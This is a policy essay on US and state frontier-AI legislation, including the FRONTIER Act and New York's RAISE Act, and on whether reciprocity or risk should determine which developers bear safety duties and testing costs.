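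Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill on 23 July 2026, with four more sponsors from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The biggest change is to what developers would get in return for safety duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that states could no longer impose their own rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. They could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. AB 2013 would probably survive, because it is not among the laws the summary lists as targets and its requirement for a general summary of training data is hard to describe as a rule about catastrophic risk. The revised exchange is close to the one-to-one trade Bullock wanted.

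The duties come in three tiers:

- Any company that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish a report with each release and report critical incidents.
- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pass a yearly check that it follows its framework.
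- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also have a licensed organisation assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

The June draft covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue, so it would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. The bill would require such a laboratory to report incidents. However, under the bill, a developer that took in $4 billion and spent $12 billion over three years would not need an assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate, which the June draft would have required. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the deadline for incident reports is now 72 hours.

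The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing in which the secretary had to justify it. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only if the secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

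This power burdens developers but also benefits them. According to the summary, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a company might value time limits, written reasons and a hearing more than relief from three similar state laws.

The sponsors argue that national rules are simpler and narrowly targeted. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by Capitol Releases, contrasts the bill's uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork". Obernolte says the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Capitol Releases also carries comments from Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI, who had worried about the June draft but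 praised the bill's narrower preemption and its audit rules.

The FRONTIER Act is a much fairer exchange than the June draft, but it has two weaknesses. Officials could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models, and the states could not fill the gap with their own audits. The official summary also gives no end date for the limits on state law. A permanent limit would be worse for the public than a three-year freeze, even though it covers fewer subjects.

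### Congress in the autumn

By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another version of the same trade. Their bill would override state AI laws. In return, developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and had not published the bill's text.

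In the House, the FRONTIER Act was awaiting action by the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline for a further bipartisan safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

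### What developers have offered

Developers have also proposed exchanges. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies could get relief from state AI rules by voluntarily giving the federal government access to their models. The companies would have traded access they controlled for relief from rules that belonged to the states' voters. The government could have examined the models but would have gained no new power to stop a release.

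OpenAI has since published a blueprint for a federal law with firmer requirements, including evaluations for severe risks, independent audits and safety conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on testing methods that do not yet exist. That is a serious problem for any bargain that gives developers their benefit up front. If Congress overrode state law immediately and agreeing on a reliable test took four years, developers would have the benefit for four years before they had to pass one.

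By contrast, the assessments and audits that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November would be mandatory, so a company could not avoid them by declining a benefit.

### How much safety a benefit can buy

Developers who are free to refuse a bargain will accept only safety duties that cost them no more than the benefit is worth to them. That limit can be low, as in the earlier example of a risky release, where the developer expected to pay only $10 million on average for a possible $100 billion disaster, while safeguards that would halve the chance cost $20 million.

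Suppose a legislature offers a company full immunity from lawsuits if it adopts safeguards that cost $20 million. Immunity would save the company $10 million in expected compensation, so it would refuse if it cared only about profit. The public would be better off if it accepted, since the safeguards would prevent $50 million of expected damage and victims would give up only the $10 million. Immunity is worth too little to the company because it would never have paid for most of the damage. This is a general problem with offering protection from lawsuits in return for work on catastrophic risk, since the larger the possible disaster is compared with the company, the less its legal liability matters to it.

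Relief from state law may be worth more, but the public loses much of what developers gain. The three state frontier laws are nearly the same, so a single national version would save developers only a little paperwork. Protection from stricter laws that states might pass later is more valuable. Giving up those laws would harm the public if they would have prevented accidents, but not if they would have been wasteful.

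### When the benefit ends

Duties that depend on a benefit can disappear with it, even if the model is no safer. If Congress enacted the RISE Act and later repealed the immunity, developers could then take down their model specifications. Under SB 813, a company that decided the presumption wasn't worth the trouble could have let its certificate lapse and kept selling the same model.

The Great American AI Act would have avoided part of this problem by making the duties compulsory while the law was in force. But the duties and the freeze would have expired together after three years unless Congress renewed them, and developers would have had a strong interest in renewing only the freeze. If Congress did nothing, the states could presumably have enforced their old laws again, but their staff would have gone three years without receiving incident reports or reading safety frameworks.

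The FRONTIER Act's duties apply whether or not a developer accepts the benefit offered in exchange, so a developer could not escape them by giving that benefit up. If a later Congress restored the states' powers, the federal audits and incident reports would continue unless it repealed them too. Legislators who want the same result from another exchange could write the safety duties as ordinary law and put the benefit in a separate section with its own expiry date.

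## Whom each argument would bind: five cases

American lawmakers pick out frontier developers by computing power, revenue and spending. The arguments for regulating them would each pick out a different set of companies. Five cases, two of them at least partly imagined, make the differences clear:

- a large American frontier developer, such as OpenAI
- an imagined developer with equally capable models, which used private money and trained only on licensed and synthetic (machine-generated) data
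- Apertus, an open model that Swiss universities built with public money
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that lets anyone download its models' weights
- a search or drug company that gains a lot from public goods but trains no frontier model

Four of the five questions about a duty have roughly the same answer in every case, because the answers depend on the argument and not on the company.

| Argument | What the company owes | To whom | How much | When the duty ends |
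|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair play | What other participants give, such as credit or openness | The people who keep the scheme going | A share in proportion to the benefit | When it has done its share |
| Bargain | The agreed terms, which can include safety tests | The government that grants the benefit | Whatever the terms say | When the agreement or the benefit ends |
| Harm | Compensation, and sometimes safer practices under a court order | The people it injures | Their losses | When it has paid and the harmful activity has stopped |
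| Risk | Tests, precautions and reports | Anyone the model could hurt | Enough to match the chance and size of the damage | When the model no longer adds much danger |

The remaining question is who carries the duty, and there the cases come apart.

### Two equally dangerous developers

All four arguments can apply to the large American developer at once. It may owe credit to Wikipedia's editors, the audits it promised to a state in return for immunity, and the cost of repairs to a hacked company. Only the risk argument implies that it must test its next model even if it has made no agreement and hurt nobody.

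Suppose a rival has bought a licence for every book, article and line of code it uses. Its synthetic data must also come from models that were not trained on scraped pages, or it would be using the open web indirectly. Like many companies, this rival still relies on published science and publicly trained staff, but it has not taken any novelist's work without permission.

A safety law based on a debt for data would exempt this rival, however dangerous its models were, and could encourage other developers to buy licences too. If the safety duties cost $500 million a year and licences cost $300 million, a company that cared only about profit would buy the licences to avoid the duties.

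Nobody is known to have built a frontier model this way, but the same problem arises when a developer licenses only some of its data. Each licence it buys reduces what it owes for data, while its models may be getting more dangerous.

### Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal technology institute in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 and an update, Apertus 1.5, in July 2026. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, and Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token:

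6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 6% of the American threshold and just under two-thirds of the European one. Later training counts towards the total under the state laws, but the update would have needed about 15 times as much computing as the original run to bring the total to 10^26. In the announcement by the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and a Basel news site uses it to prepare local political news.

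Apertus has probably had more public support relative to its capability than any of the other four. The supercomputing centre contributed over 10 million hours of computing on its AI chips, according to Swisscom (2025), a Swiss telecoms company and partner in the project. That is enough to run all 4,096 chips used in the largest training runs for about 100 days. Under the bargain argument, the Swiss public bodies that paid could have demanded almost any safety test as a condition of their support.

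The fair play argument applies too, although the team has already given a good deal back. It left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even when its copies predated the opt-out. It also published its model weights, code and data preparation scripts. Under the risk argument, Apertus owes much less, mainly checks suited to translation and newsroom work. A safety law based on public support would impose heavier obligations on Apertus than on the imagined developer, even though that developer's models are far more dangerous.

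The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and a computing consortium called Empire AI, which the state helps to fund. These exemptions would be odd if public support were the reason for the duties. Exempting universities makes sense on grounds of risk as long as they train modest models, but it would be a mistake if one trained a frontier model.

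### Moonshot

Moonshot's models are close to the frontier. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points when it came out in October, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

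Moonshot probably trained on much the same web pages as its American rivals. This is hard to confirm, because *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that Moonshot did not disclose its datasets when it launched the previous model. If it did use those pages, Wikipedia's editors have the same fair play claim against Moonshot, in Beijing, as against a company in San Francisco.

Moonshot could reply that it has repaid the commons by publishing its weights, since Creative Commons suggested openness as one return people might ask for. But publication also makes the model harder to control, because nobody can withdraw downloaded copies. Moonshot did take a precaution that fits the risk argument. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the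 model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation to copy abilities from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the evidence was lacking. Even if the accusation is true, Moonshot's debt would be to Anthropic, and settling it would not make Kimi safer.

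A bargain between Moonshot and Washington is hard to imagine. Moonshot gets few American protections, and export controls bar sales of the best chips to it. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports an official's claim that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips anyway, which Nvidia's chief executive disputes. The United States could offer to sell Moonshot those chips in return for safety tests, but that would give up the advantage the controls are meant to protect. China's government could attach terms to its own support for the company.

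Under the harm argument, a hospital that lost money to an attack using Moonshot's Kimi model could sue, but it would have to show that Moonshot was responsible for what a stranger did with a downloaded copy, and then collect from a company in China. Under the risk argument, Moonshot would have the same duties as an American developer but would have to do more of the work before release.

The law partly reflects this. New York's act covers any frontier model operating in the state, wherever its developer is based, but its fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Next Web's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* put Moonshot's annual recurring revenue at $300 million in June 2026. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* estimates that the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by August. Five months at that rate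 would bring in about $417 million, so with earlier sales its 2026 revenue could total roughly $500 million, just as New York's law takes effect. A New York business that runs a downloaded copy would have no obligations under the act. Companies that only host or use other people's models don't count as frontier developers, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

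### Search and drug companies

A search company copies a very large part of the web, and a drug company can build a product worth billions on publicly funded biology. If benefiting from other people's work creates a debt, both companies owe a large one, though the search company can argue that it repays some of it by sending visitors to the sites it copies. The bargain argument binds either company only if it accepts a grant or other benefit with conditions attached.

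Neither has a frontier model to test, so either could reciprocate for these benefits with money or openness but hardly with AI safety work. The drug company does have to run clinical trials before selling a medicine, because the medicine could injure patients, but a company that discovered its drug entirely with private money must run the same trials. Medicine regulators have treated who funded the research as separate from what tests a product needs.

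### Too many companies and too few

| Case | Fair play | Bargain | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American developer | Yes, mostly for credit and openness | If it accepts an offer | Once it injures someone | Yes, heavily |
| Equal developer, licensed data only | Hardly | If it accepts an offer | Once it injures someone | Yes, just as heavily |
| Apertus | Yes, but it has given much back | Yes, on its funders' terms | Once it injures someone | Lightly |
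| Moonshot | Yes, if it used the open web | Not at present with the US | Once it injures someone, if victims can collect | Yes, heavily |
| Search or drug company | Yes | If it accepts an offer | Once its products injure someone | Not for frontier AI |

The fair play argument would bind companies that pose no special danger and would nearly leave out one that does. The bargain argument's reach depends on which companies want what the government is offering, and a company may want it whether or not it is dangerous.

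A defender could narrow the fair play argument to companies that have both used the commons and built a frontier model. This version would not bind Apertus or the search company. But the reason for adding the second condition is that frontier models are dangerous, and once danger determines which companies are bound, the benefit's only remaining effect is to exempt the licensed developer.

The harm column is almost the same in every row. Under the harm argument, a developer that tests dangerous models carelessly but has not yet caused harm owes no more than a careful one. Courts can do a great deal after an accident, but a legislature can't use this argument to decide which companies to inspect beforehand.

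The risk column matches the danger most closely. It is less useful for general safety research, such as a government laboratory's work on better tests, because the danger of any one model doesn't determine how to divide the cost of that research. Benefit might be more useful there.

### Benefit to divide the bill, risk to set the duties

Writers on climate justice have long combined reasons of this kind. A policy brief from the think tank FEPS (2023) separates the question of who should bear the costs of climate change from that of how much countries must cut emissions. The philosopher Heyward (2021), in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?*, also separates the duty to act from the duty to pay for it. She considers three principles for sharing the cost, which charge those who caused the problem, those who gained from it, or those who can best afford it.

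Heyward's ways of combining principles also apply to the reciprocity argument, though the comparison with the climate debate isn't exact. The gains in the climate debate come from burning fossil fuels, which caused the damage, while the gains in the reciprocity argument come from other people's help, which may have damaged nothing.

If either danger or benefit were enough to make a company pay for AI testing, the search engine would have to pay. If both were necessary, the licensed developer would pay nothing, even for tests on its own models. It would be better for danger to determine which companies must pay and what they must do, and for benefit to determine only how they divide the shared costs.

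New York's oversight fee provides part of the mechanism for this, though the act doesn't specify how to calculate each developer's "pro rata" share. Suppose a state extended the fee to fund a testing laboratory that costs $200 million a year. The laboratory spends $40 million testing each of three developers' models and $80 million on research into better tests. Each developer pays for its own tests, and those that trained on the open web split the research cost in proportion to their AI revenue, as a rough measure of what they gained from the web.

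| Developer | AI revenue | Tests on its own models | Share of research | Total fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open web | $30bn | $40m | $60m | $100m |
| B, open web | $10bn | $40m | $20m | $60m |
| C, licensed data only | $10bn | $40m | $0 | $40m |

If A licensed all its data next year, its share of the research bill would fall, but its models would still go through the same tests.

Under this design, however, Developer C would use the better tests without paying for the research behind them, which itself looks like free riding. The money would also go to a laboratory rather than to the people whose work A and B copied, so a novelist could fairly say that A and B still owed her.

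Heyward questions whether benefit should have a supporting role at all. She argues that if gaining from an injustice creates a duty, it does so whether or not those who caused the problem have paid, so there is no obvious reason to apply the duty only when they haven't. Other writers use benefit to limit what someone owes, but she thinks ability to pay is a better limit. She concludes that benefit should either be a main principle or may be unnecessary.

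The same is true of the fee. If the state divided the research bill by revenue alone, A would pay $48 million and B and C $16 million each, and the state wouldn't have to find out who had trained on what. Charging for unlicensed data would still give developers a reason to pay authors, and some people will think it fairer, but the laboratory would work equally well without that charge.

Neither version deals with Moonshot. Separating the duty to act from the duty to pay helps a little, because a government can download Kimi's weights and run many of the tests itself, but it can't easily charge Moonshot for them. Charging American developers for tests on a Chinese rival's model would be hard to justify by what they had received or the danger of their own models, so taxpayers, who get the protection, would probably have to pay.
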